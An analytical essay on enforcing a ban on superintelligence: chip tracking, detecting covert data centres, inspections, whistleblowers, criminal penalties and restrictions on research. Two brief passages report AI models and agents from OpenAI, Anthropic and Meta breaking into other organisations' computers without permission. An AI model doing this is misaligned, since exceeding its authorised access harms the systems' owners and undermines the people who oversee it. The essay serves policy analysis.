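A state with 1,000 H100s at full use would need about 12 days to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which MIRI's ban begins. Real training runs seldom keep chips more than half busy, which doubles the time. With 16 half-busy chips, the run would take about four years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume that the developer uses 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit.

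Each H100 draws 700 watts. The last column below gives Scher and colleagues' opinion of how hard a cluster would be to find. Nobody has tested that opinion against a state trying to hide one.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, full use | Half use | Power for the chips alone | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 70 MW | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 56 hours | 7 MW | Probably fairly easy |
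| 1,000 | 12 days | 23 days | 0.7 MW | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 8 months | 70 kW | Possibly difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 4 years | 11 kW | Difficult |

The other server components and the cooling would add to the power the chips use, perhaps doubling it. A cluster of 1,000 chips would then use about as much electricity as a hospital. Such a cluster could break the ban within a month, and it is unclear whether a foreign intelligence service would notice it.

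However, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would not produce a superintelligence with today's methods. Nobody knows how much compute that would take. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 H100s would need 32 years at full use. A state in a hurry would want something like 100,000, which could finish in four months. So for now, the programmes that matter most would also be the easiest to detect, because they would need so many chips.

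### Following the chips

The best place to start looking is the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Even a classified project probably bought its chips from a company that kept records. Investigators could use sales records from these companies and from server builders to list who had received chips in the past few years, then compare the list with what each state had declared.

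Under the revised agreement, monitors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site, and states would give 14 days' notice before anyone moved one. Broken chips would count as working until monitors had certified their destruction, so that a state couldn't falsely report chips as broken and keep them.

Sales records do not cover smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If the lower figure is right and investigators recovered 99 per cent of them, the remaining 1,000 could complete a forbidden run in 12 days. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that enough untracked chips could undermine a ban even if they were a small share of the world's total, and that governments that see a ban coming may stockpile chips beforehand. China also has a young chip industry, and other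 countries would depend on China for that industry's records.

Records show who bought a chip, but not where it is now. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared site, and would update its register at least every 90 days after that. To find the clusters, a state could require owners to report their chips, offer to buy them, question the technicians who build data centres, or have police pose as buyers.

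Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a 120-day deadline, but their timetable is slower. Monitors would reach clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but the smallest only after two years. Most honest governments would probably miss the deadline, which would make it harder to identify the dishonest ones.

The government conducting the search may be the one hiding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that the likely cheats are well-resourced states and considers two remedies. Foreign inspectors could count the chips and install cameras, which would work immediately, but only if the state let them in. Alternatively, each chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip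 is near the server. But the chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could fake them. Today's chips are probably not secure enough to prevent this.

The same study still recommends tracking chips over searching for covert data centres, which may be hard to spot. Better methods of training over long distances could also let many small sites train one model together.

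### Power, heat and spies

A large data centre is hard to hide from a satellite. It needs substations and transmission lines, and nearly all the electricity it uses ends up as heat, which infrared cameras can detect. A state could bury the power lines, but satellites would detect the digging. Hiding the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power might work better. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors visit sites such as aluminium smelters and desalination plants to check for hidden computers.

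Satellites are much less useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, because many ordinary buildings use that much power. A state could also divide the work among smaller sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 chips each would match a cluster of 1,000 if they could exchange data fast enough, and each would draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. The agreement limits the memory of unmonitored clusters, because large models need a lot of it. It also forbids networks of such sites, but someone would still have to find them. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic from distributed training, though he concedes that a competent adversary might get around this.

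Besides watching buildings, intelligence services might intercept messages, trace payments for rented chips, notice a burst of hiring or recruit an insider. The revised agreement borrows a rule from Cold War arms treaties that forbids states to interfere with each other's satellites and sensors or deliberately hide things from them. A programme that took its staff, money and premises from an existing secret agency would give foreign spies few new signs to notice.

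In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests using the methods spies have used against secret weapons programmes, and cites Britain's 2004 Butler review. The precedent is awkward because the government ordered that review after its intelligence on Iraq's weapons turned out to be wrong. An intelligence service that expects to find a hidden programme may wrongly conclude that one exists. Scher also thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint.

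### Why a hidden programme could shrink

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls threefold every year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years, so a run of about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. Sixteen H100s could finish that run in 27 days at full use, or 54 at half use. The owner would have to report a run of that size, but the hardware would be legal and nobody would be monitoring it. After a little over four years, training an equally capable model would take less than 10²² FLOP, and the owner would no longer have to report the run.

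The agreement's technical body could lower the limits to keep pace. But to give the same assurance after three years, it would have to cut the chip limit from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100, which a couple of good gaming cards might exceed. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training, although they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

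They also worry about sudden jumps in progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on its own, equal to roughly two years of progress. Another such invention could arrive with little warning.

The arithmetic is less alarming than it looks, because people can already download models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI deliberately set its limit below the level it considers dangerous. If training a superintelligence would take 10²⁷ FLOP today, training efficiency would have to triple every year for a little over nine years before 16 H100s could train one in a month. But MIRI expects that the ban might have to last for decades.

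Barnett cites newer estimates of the rate that range from 3 to 60 times a year, which suggests that nobody has measured it well. At 60, one year's progress would reduce a run of 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in 12 days, and the nine years would become two and a half. The gains may also be smaller for small training runs. Scher cites 2025 research which found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of the training. If they mainly help large runs, the threefold figure overstates what a small hidden cluster could do.

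A ban would itself slow this progress. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level once the work became illegal, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the nine years would become at least ninety. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since those who carried on would pursue the most promising ideas. Even a much smaller slowdown would keep chip counting useful to inspectors for many more years.

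Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He thinks states could reverse a refusal to admit inspectors. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, presumably because nobody can unlearn a published method. He says the same of creating a dangerous model, which might take 10,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Since nobody knows when governments would lose this ability for good, he recommends taking easy precautions now. Governments could, for example, encourage small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying their own.

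### Watching the researchers

Chip counts would do little to enforce a ban on research. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is less than half of what MIRI would let anyone own without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would need more chips to confirm its results, which would make it easier to detect.

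Technical staff are easier to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000, of whom a few hundred are probably critical. Under the revised agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview such people, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations whose legal work resembled the forbidden kind. If several well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, that would be a clue to a hidden programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and concluded that work on a bomb was under way.

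A state could coach the people it offered for interview, and the agreement lets its officials oversee the interviews, supposedly to prevent misconduct. It could also staff the programme with unknown graduates or with foreign researchers who had moved to escape the ban. If AI systems come to do most AI research, as several companies intend, a state would need chips and a capable model but hardly any of the people on the list.

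Scher's paper sets out 28 mechanisms for enforcing a research ban. He drew up a larger set from precedent, related fields and how AI research works, then dropped the least promising. Eight of the 28 are for uncovering covert projects, 12 are for monitoring declared organisations, five are for checking what declared chips are doing, and three are for stopping the spread of dangerous models, methods and data. He ranked the mechanisms in each group informally, using judgement rather than trials to weigh drawbacks, such as development time and lost privacy, against how well they would probably work. Scher and Barnett both work at MIRI, which wants the ban, but neither oversells the methods, and Scher is unsure how easy verification would be.

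For covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, followed by intelligence on known suspects, intelligence to find unknown ones, interviews, and international search warrants. Next come public statements by leaders that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it, then lie detectors, and finally sting operations. Lie detectors deserve their low rank, since the CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two tests while spying for Moscow.

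Some checks on declared sites would also hamper a hidden programme. A covert team might invent a better training method on a few secret chips and then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster. Reviewers who checked the code of every large run for unfamiliar methods could prevent this. Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements, which would suggest someone was still doing forbidden research. But neither check would help if the state also had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge.

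No single detection method has to be very good. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to cheat, a leader who put the danger at 5 per cent would comply if the chance of being caught in time was above about 41 per cent. Four independent methods, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would together exceed that. But the methods are not independent, because a programme with few chips, few people and no foreign contacts would probably escape several of them at once.

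### Whistleblowers and asylum

The revised agreement would protect anyone, including officials and suppliers as well as employees, who in good faith gave credible information about a violation. It would also protect relatives and close associates put at risk as a result. Governments would have to forbid retaliation, and mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement.

A state that was secretly building a superintelligence would presumably ignore that rule too, so the promise of asylum matters more. Other members would offer whistleblowers and their families protection, travel documents and help in leaving. A 1949 US law similarly let the government admit up to 100 defectors and their immediate families a year, and a 1992 US law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union, including weapons experts. The 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment,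 because it does not clearly cover persecution for reporting an AI project.

Paying whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI mentions rewards but leaves them out of the text of its draft, because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

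However, the draft seriously undermines its promise to protect whistleblowers' identities by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese programme would in effect be reporting it to Beijing, and the details could identify the engineer even without a name. An American would have the same problem with Washington. Either might do better to go straight to the other country's embassy, but their own government would probably call that espionage.

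States can also reduce the risk of exposure by telling each worker as little as possible, restricting travel, and punishing leakers severely, which discourages others. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him.

### Challenge inspections

Once a tip or a satellite picture points to a site, inspectors have to visit it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this power. Governments may fear being wrong, revealing their sources, or provoking a similar demand in return.

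MIRI's proposals copy the idea. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty requires a majority of the 15-member council to approve each inspection. The revised agreement requires consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes within 12 hours to stop it. That rule seems better suited to a ban on superintelligence, because a country that cheated would need a very large coalition to block an inspection.

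Under the revised agreement, the host must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials from other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The chemical convention is slower, since a host can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. The host and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, who report only what is relevant to the agreement. No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

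These rules would work well against a large data centre. Inspectors would easily recognise the racks and cooling equipment, and a state could hardly remove them in a day while others watched the gates. Erasing the files would not help, because an undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is already a violation. The rules would work less well against small sites, because three servers are enough to exceed the limit and would fit in a van that could leave before the watchers arrived. The cap of 20 is also tight for countries with thousands of data centres, and a few false alarms would use up much of it.

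The host may also refuse an inspection. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, asked to visit two places in North Korea because it suspected the country had made more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea turned the inspectors away and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors never got in, but other governments learned a good deal from the refusal.

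### The lesson of Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid the purpose of Biopreparat, the civilian front for its germ weapons programme, for about 15 years, even though Biopreparat probably employed 30,000 people or more at its peak. Moscow had set it up within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Western intelligence services suspected that the Soviet Union was still working on germ weapons, but they did not understand the scale of the programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a trip to Paris.

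Even a fatal accident had not exposed the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. After Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had months to clean up beforehand, but the visitors still left convinced that the work was offensive. Russia admitted the programme's existence only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

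A large AI programme would in some ways be easier to find than a biological weapons programme. AI chips come from a handful of factories and large clusters need a lot of power, whereas germs can be grown from a few cells in equipment that vaccine makers also use. MIRI's agreement would also have many inspectors, while the biological convention had none.

But an AI programme would need far fewer people. If Biopreparat averaged 15,000 staff over its 15 hidden years, they had worked about 225,000 person-years before a defector exposed it. A secret AI project with 500 staff working for three years would add up to only 1,500. At the Soviet rate, the chance that a staff member would expose it in that time is less than 1 per cent.

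This crude estimate rests on a single case and is probably too pessimistic. Many of Biopreparat's staff knew little about its real purpose, few could travel, and no treaty offered them asylum. AI researchers often have friends and former colleagues abroad, and some might believe the project would kill their own children. But even if they were ten times as likely to defect, the chance would be only about 6 per cent. That is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers should rank first, as Scher has them, if the project is small.

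An accident might expose an AI project if its agents broke into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's did. Investigators would then have to trace the attack to its source, and the government responsible would very likely offer a cover story, as Soviet officials did in 1979.

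## Penalties for people and companies who continue

The Sanders-Casar bill has the most specific penalties of the current proposals. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that this would forcibly dissolve a company, cancel its charter and permanently end its business. According to Tom's Guide, the government could also seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

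The prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people acting on their own. An executive who approved an illegal training run would therefore face more legal risk than the engineers who carried it out. The summary by Sanders and Casar gives the same 20-year maximum for breaking the permanent ban and for breaking the temporary pause. In theory, someone who fine-tuned a large but harmless model during the pause could get as long a sentence as someone who built a superintelligence, because any difference would be left to the judge's discretion.

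Dissolving a company is hard. American companies usually get their charters from a state, most often Delaware, so Congress would be abolishing a state's creation. Federal regulators can already close a nationally chartered bank after a conviction for money laundering, but the penalty is so severe that prosecutors have been reluctant to seek convictions. In 2012 the Justice Department settled with HSBC, which had let drug cartels launder money, partly because a conviction might have cost the bank its American licence and shaken the financial system. Prosecutors would have similar reasons not to seek the conviction of an AI company whose models ran in thousands of hospitals and offices.

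Courts also make mistakes. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing the investigation into its client Enron. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained.

Dissolving a company would still leave its staff free to take their knowledge to a competitor or another country. Liquidators normally sell a company's assets to pay its creditors, and an AI company's most valuable asset may be its model weights. The power to seize the weights probably matters more than the power to cancel the company's charter.

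The British bill would create new criminal offences, possibly punishable by large fines or imprisonment, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty would leave each country to set penalties that are proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter people. MIRI mentions the Atomic Energy Act as a possible model, including its death penalty for leaking nuclear secrets with treasonous intent, though Congress removed that penalty in 1969.

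### The comparison with weapons laws

Sanders and Casar call their 20-year maximum "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) attributes the comparison to press coverage, but the sponsors make it in their own summary. The comparison is accurate for one nuclear weapons law but not for the most relevant one.

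The maximum sentence for building a superintelligence would be 20 years. This matches the maximum under section 832 of the federal criminal code for helping the nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power", which is a terrorist organisation or a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism. It is five years less than the minimum under the Atomic Energy Act for knowingly helping to develop an atomic weapon without authority, which carries 25 years to life.

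The laws that implement the biological and chemical weapons conventions are also harsher. The table includes one other AI bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling Americas Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), which Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced. Its penalties come from export control law.

| Law or bill | Offence | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Helping to develop an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
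| 18 U.S.C. 832 | Helping a terrorist power's weapons programme | Wilful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Developing a biological weapon | Knowing | Up to life |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 | Developing a chemical weapon | Knowing | Any number of years; life or death if someone dies |
| Hawley bill | Moving AI technology to or from China | Wilful | Up to 20 years |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Building superintelligence or breaking the pause | Reckless | Up to 20 years |

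The third column shows where the Sanders-Casar bill is stricter than all the others. Acting wilfully usually means knowing that you are breaking the law. Acting knowingly means knowing what you are doing, whether or not you know it is illegal. Acting recklessly means being aware of a serious and unjustified risk and carrying on anyway. An executive who honestly expected a new model to stay within the law would have a good defence under the first two standards, but could be convicted under the third if they knew of the risk, and a few emails from the safety team raising concerns might be enough to prove that.

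This lower standard makes sense for a technology that developers might create by accident, but it could also apply to many people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. Sanders's office cites cases of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta getting into other organisations' computers without permission. After those reports, anyone training a similar model could hardly claim not to know the risk.

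### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Suppose a company is two months into a training run that its managers expect to produce a superintelligence. Under an outcome ban, nobody has yet committed the main offence, because the system doesn't exist. If prosecutors wait until it does, they may be too late to protect anyone.

Prosecutors could instead charge the managers with an attempt, which the bill would also punish. But American courts generally require proof that the defendant took a substantial step towards the crime and intended to commit it, so recklessness is not enough. The bill's lower standard would therefore be least useful before the system existed, which is when the government would most want to prosecute.

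Intent would be easy to prove now, since several companies say they want to build superintelligence and one is called Safe Superintelligence. After a ban, companies would presumably avoid such names and describe the same work as something ordinary, such as office automation, which would make intent harder to prove.

The prosecutor would also have to show that the system met the legal definition, or would have met it. If the definition is better-than-human performance "across most domains", each side would hire experts to argue about what counts as a domain. Proving that a system could disempower humanity would be harder still, because nobody can demonstrate that to a court.

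A judge might reject such an uncertain definition altogether. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for defendants whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had been imagining a typical version of each crime and guessing how dangerous it was, and the Court held that this gave people too little warning. But the Court did not object in general to laws that apply a broad standard to what a defendant actually did. A prosecutor would therefore have a better chance with test results from a finished model than with a forecast about a half-trained one.

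Companies could also exploit an outcome definition as they exploit tax law, by staying just within the limit and hiring auditors to confirm it. An AI developer could train a system to slightly below the forbidden level, document its failures as evidence of compliance, and leave a customer to raise it to that level. The Sanders-Casar bill tries to prevent this. Its first summary covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, although lawyers could dispute what counts as easy.

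Regulators could keep the line between legal and illegal AI work vague on purpose and judge companies by whether they respect the aim of the law. Some tax authorities do this. Japan's can disregard certain transactions that reduce tax improperly, even if each step was legal. In 2016 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the tax authority's refusal to let Yahoo Japan use a purchased company's losses to cut its own tax bill. An AI regulator could publish guidance and answer companies' questions, but still disregard a loophole that someone had used in bad faith.

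This would work for permits and shutdown orders, but much less well for prison sentences. Yahoo Japan only had to pay more tax, but a person facing 20 years in prison has a stronger claim to know in advance what the law forbids. A ban also has to work in every country, and vague rules may drive multinational companies to countries with clearer or weaker ones.

Another answer is strict liability, which means punishing people for their actions regardless of what they knew or intended. American courts accept this for minor offences. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in one of its warehouses, although he had told his staff to deal with them. His fine was $250. But in *Staples v. United States* (1994), which concerned an unregistered machine gun and a possible ten-year sentence, the Court required proof that the owner knew the gun could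 fire automatically. It would probably be at least as demanding about a 20-year sentence. Strict liability would suit fines and the loss of a company's licence better.

A compute limit avoids most of these problems. A prosecutor might show that a company had used 10,000 H100 chips for a single training run lasting 30 days. At half their maximum speed, the chips would have passed the House bill's limit of 10²⁵ operations after about 23 days, using almost four million kilowatt-hours of electricity, excluding cooling. The prosecutor could confirm this with purchase records, electricity bills and the logs of the run. The managers would find it hard to argue that they didn't know how large the run was, because they would have had to budget for it.

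They might say instead that the chips had been running finished models, or that there had been several separate training runs, each below the limit. American banking law requires banks to report cash deposits above $10,000 and makes it a crime to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. The bill's rule against circumvention could similarly ban splitting training runs, though prosecutors would have to prove that the developer had split the work to avoid the limit.

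MIRI's treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, but an American prosecutor couldn't use that presumption in a criminal trial. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that judges may not tell jurors to presume a defendant's intent. Congress would have to make a training run over the limit a crime in itself, even if the model was harmless.

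Finally, the court needs jurisdiction. MIRI's drafters imagine a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Their treaty would make each country responsible for stopping its part of the work and forbid states to fund, host, supervise or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. The Atomic Energy Act applies to people "inside or outside of the United States", and the chemical weapons law also applies to Americans abroad. Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't specify whether their ban would apply abroad, and American courts presume that a law applies only within the country unless Congress says otherwise.

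Without such a clause, researchers could continue legally by moving abroad, which is one difficulty with a ban in a single country. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, says that a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far, though he thinks a pause of several years may be necessary and wants a federal AI agency.

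### Banning research and publication

Under Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty, the Research Controls division of a new international agency would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Scientists could do controlled research if their government monitored it and gave the division access. Banned research would be illegal for everyone, and states could not teach it, publish it or help others collaborate on it. The restricted fields would include training methods, chip design and any approach to AI beyond machine learning.

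An algorithm is an idea, and the First Amendment protects the publication of ideas. If a mathematician used pencil and paper to work out a much faster way to train neural networks, then posted the proof online, she would have used no chips and built no system. A government that imprisoned her would be punishing her for what she wrote. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that computer source code is also protected speech. Governments have much more freedom to regulate training runs, because a training run is something people do with machines.

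The closest American precedent is the "born secret" doctrine. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the government decided to release it. The rule applied even to people who had never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Current law keeps this principle.

The government tested that principle in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and conversations with scientists, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print his article. The government asked Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, to stop publication. American courts rarely block a publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused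 to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren nevertheless granted the order. He reasoned that wrongly restricting the magazine's rights would do less harm than wrongly allowing an article that could lead to a nuclear war, which would leave nobody with any rights.

Supporters of a research ban would make the same argument about superintelligence. But while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" doctrine was constitutional.

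The case is a weak precedent for banning AI research. Warren's order came from a trial court and lasted about six months, and the secret got out anyway. By suing, the government had also signaled that Morland's article was worth reading. The government was trying to protect a specific bomb design that it already knew, whereas MIRI's ban would cover discoveries that nobody had made yet, in a field where tens of thousands of people already know the basics. MIRI estimates that around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

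One narrower precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government punish people for training foreign terrorist organisations, even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. This might support a ban on teaching forbidden methods to a hostile state, but the Court distinguished such training from independent speech. Another is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use what they have tried to patent. The government has done so hundreds of times for cryptography. Inventors can claim compensation, which may be one reason the law has survived. But it covers only people who apply for a patent, which someone who found a shortcut to superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

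MIRI suggests that governments start by restricting the publication and funding of research. In the United States, restricting funding would be far easier than restricting publication, because the government may choose what it pays for. It would also have less effect, because companies fund most of the research that the ban is meant to stop.

The boundary between legal and illegal research could also move quickly. In an emergency, the treaty agency's director-general could change it immediately for 30 days, and the council would have to agree to keep the change after that. An experiment might therefore become illegal while it was under way. American law allows something similar for drugs. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that the attorney general could temporarily ban a new substance without waiting for Congress. But the attorney general is an American official, and changes made by a treaty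 body may be treated differently. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, were not binding law in American courts. Congress would probably have to direct an American agency to adopt each change.

Some people would make forbidden discoveries by accident. Article IX would have each country set up a secure way to report and contain them. This is one of the more sensible parts of the draft, as long as people do not risk prosecution by reporting a discovery, since that risk would give them a good reason to keep quiet.

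The same article lets officials monitor where researchers work and live, including people who once worked on a restricted topic and stopped when the ban began. This resembles what a court may order for a convicted criminal on parole, though people who stopped would have committed no crime. The monitoring would be easier to justify for a small group. David Luan, who ran Amazon's advanced AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of computing power to build a leading model.

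### Scientists who obey their government

A scientist whose own government ordered the work is the hardest person to punish. Even if an American prosecutor brought charges, the president could pardon everyone involved. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity would also give the president at least some protection against prosecution for ordering the work, even after leaving office.

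Congress could make a prosecution under a later government easier by explicitly including public agencies in the ban. The Atomic Energy Act defines "person" to include most government agencies and foreign governments, and the AI bill could copy that definition. But a scientist whom the Justice Department had assured in writing that the project was legal would still have a strong defence.

Other countries could try to prosecute the scientist, but international law generally protects state officials from prosecution abroad for what they do in their official role. The UN's International Law Commission proposed in 2022 that this protection should not cover the worst crimes, such as genocide, torture and crimes against humanity. Its list of exceptions does not include building a dangerous AI system. The scientist might not count as an official, especially if a private contractor employed them,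 but their government would surely claim that the scientist was one.

A court would also need the scientist to be present. Extradition usually requires that the act be a crime in both countries, and China, like many states, does not extradite its own citizens. The case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who took secret centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, shows how little a court can do without extradition. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. In 2004 he confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, but he spent about five years under house arrest.

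An arrest warrant can still make travel risky. In 2018 Canada detained Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of fraud. China then imprisoned two Canadians, and all three went home in September 2021 after she reached a deal with American prosecutors. Governments might hesitate to risk a similar dispute over a scientist whom the other country considered a national hero.

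Treaty members could agree on universal jurisdiction, which lets any country try a suspect regardless of nationality or where the crime took place. The UN Convention against Torture works roughly this way. If a suspected torturer turns up in a member state, that state must extradite the suspect or consider prosecution. In the 1990s, researchers at Harvard and the University of Sussex drafted a treaty that would have applied the same rule to people who developed biological or chemical weapons, whatever their official position. Governments never adopted it, and they may be no more willing to adopt a similar treaty for AI, which many of them want.

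### A new crime against humanity

MIRI's drafters suggest in a footnote that states might expand the idea of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". They refer to the 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court (the draft misprints the date as 1988).

The Rome Statute defines a crime against humanity as one of a list of acts, such as murder, enslavement or torture, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The attack must follow the policy of a state or an organisation, and the accused must know about the attack. A researcher training a neural network is not attacking anyone in this sense, even if the system later kills people. The offence that MIRI suggests would need an amendment to the statute, which would be rather odd because it would add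 the creation of a risk to a list of atrocities.

Under the amendment, a state scientist could no longer rely on having followed orders. Article 33 sometimes relieves people of responsibility for obeying an order if they had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not obviously unlawful. But the Statute treats every order to commit a crime against humanity as obviously unlawful. It also gives officials no immunity before the court and sets no time limit on prosecution, so someone could face trial decades later under a different government.

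However, the International Criminal Court could not prosecute a newly added crime if it was committed by the citizens or on the territory of a member that rejected the amendment. Neither the United States nor China is a member. The UN Security Council can refer crimes in non-member states to the court, but either country could veto a referral. Governments also plan to negotiate a separate treaty on crimes against humanity in 2028 and 2029, which would rely on national courts. Campaigners could propose the new crime there, though many delegates would not want to include a disputed crime in a treaty about atrocities.

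MIRI's wording may also fail to cover most of the people it is meant for. Few researchers want to build superintelligence at humanity's expense. They think it will cure diseases or that they can keep it under control, and a defence lawyer could cite years of their public statements as evidence. A court could convict someone of the less dramatic offence of knowingly breaking an agreed limit.

### Paying people to stop

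Criminologists generally find that a high chance of punishment deters people more than a long sentence does. If one in 20 violators went to prison for 20 years, the average would be one year per violator. Governments might prevent more violations by offering researchers other jobs than by lengthening sentences.

The main precedent for monitoring researchers' employment and whereabouts is the International Science and Technology Center, which MIRI's draft cites. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened it in Moscow in 1994. After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists had little or no pay, and Western governments worried that Iran or North Korea would hire them. The centre supported tens of thousands of people with grants for civilian research, often a few hundred dollars a month. But those scientists had applied for the grants, whereas the monitoring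 MIRI proposes would not require researchers' consent.

The best evidence that the grants worked comes from a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, which Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the survey only measured what scientists said they might do, and those who applied for Western grants may already have been friendlier to the West.

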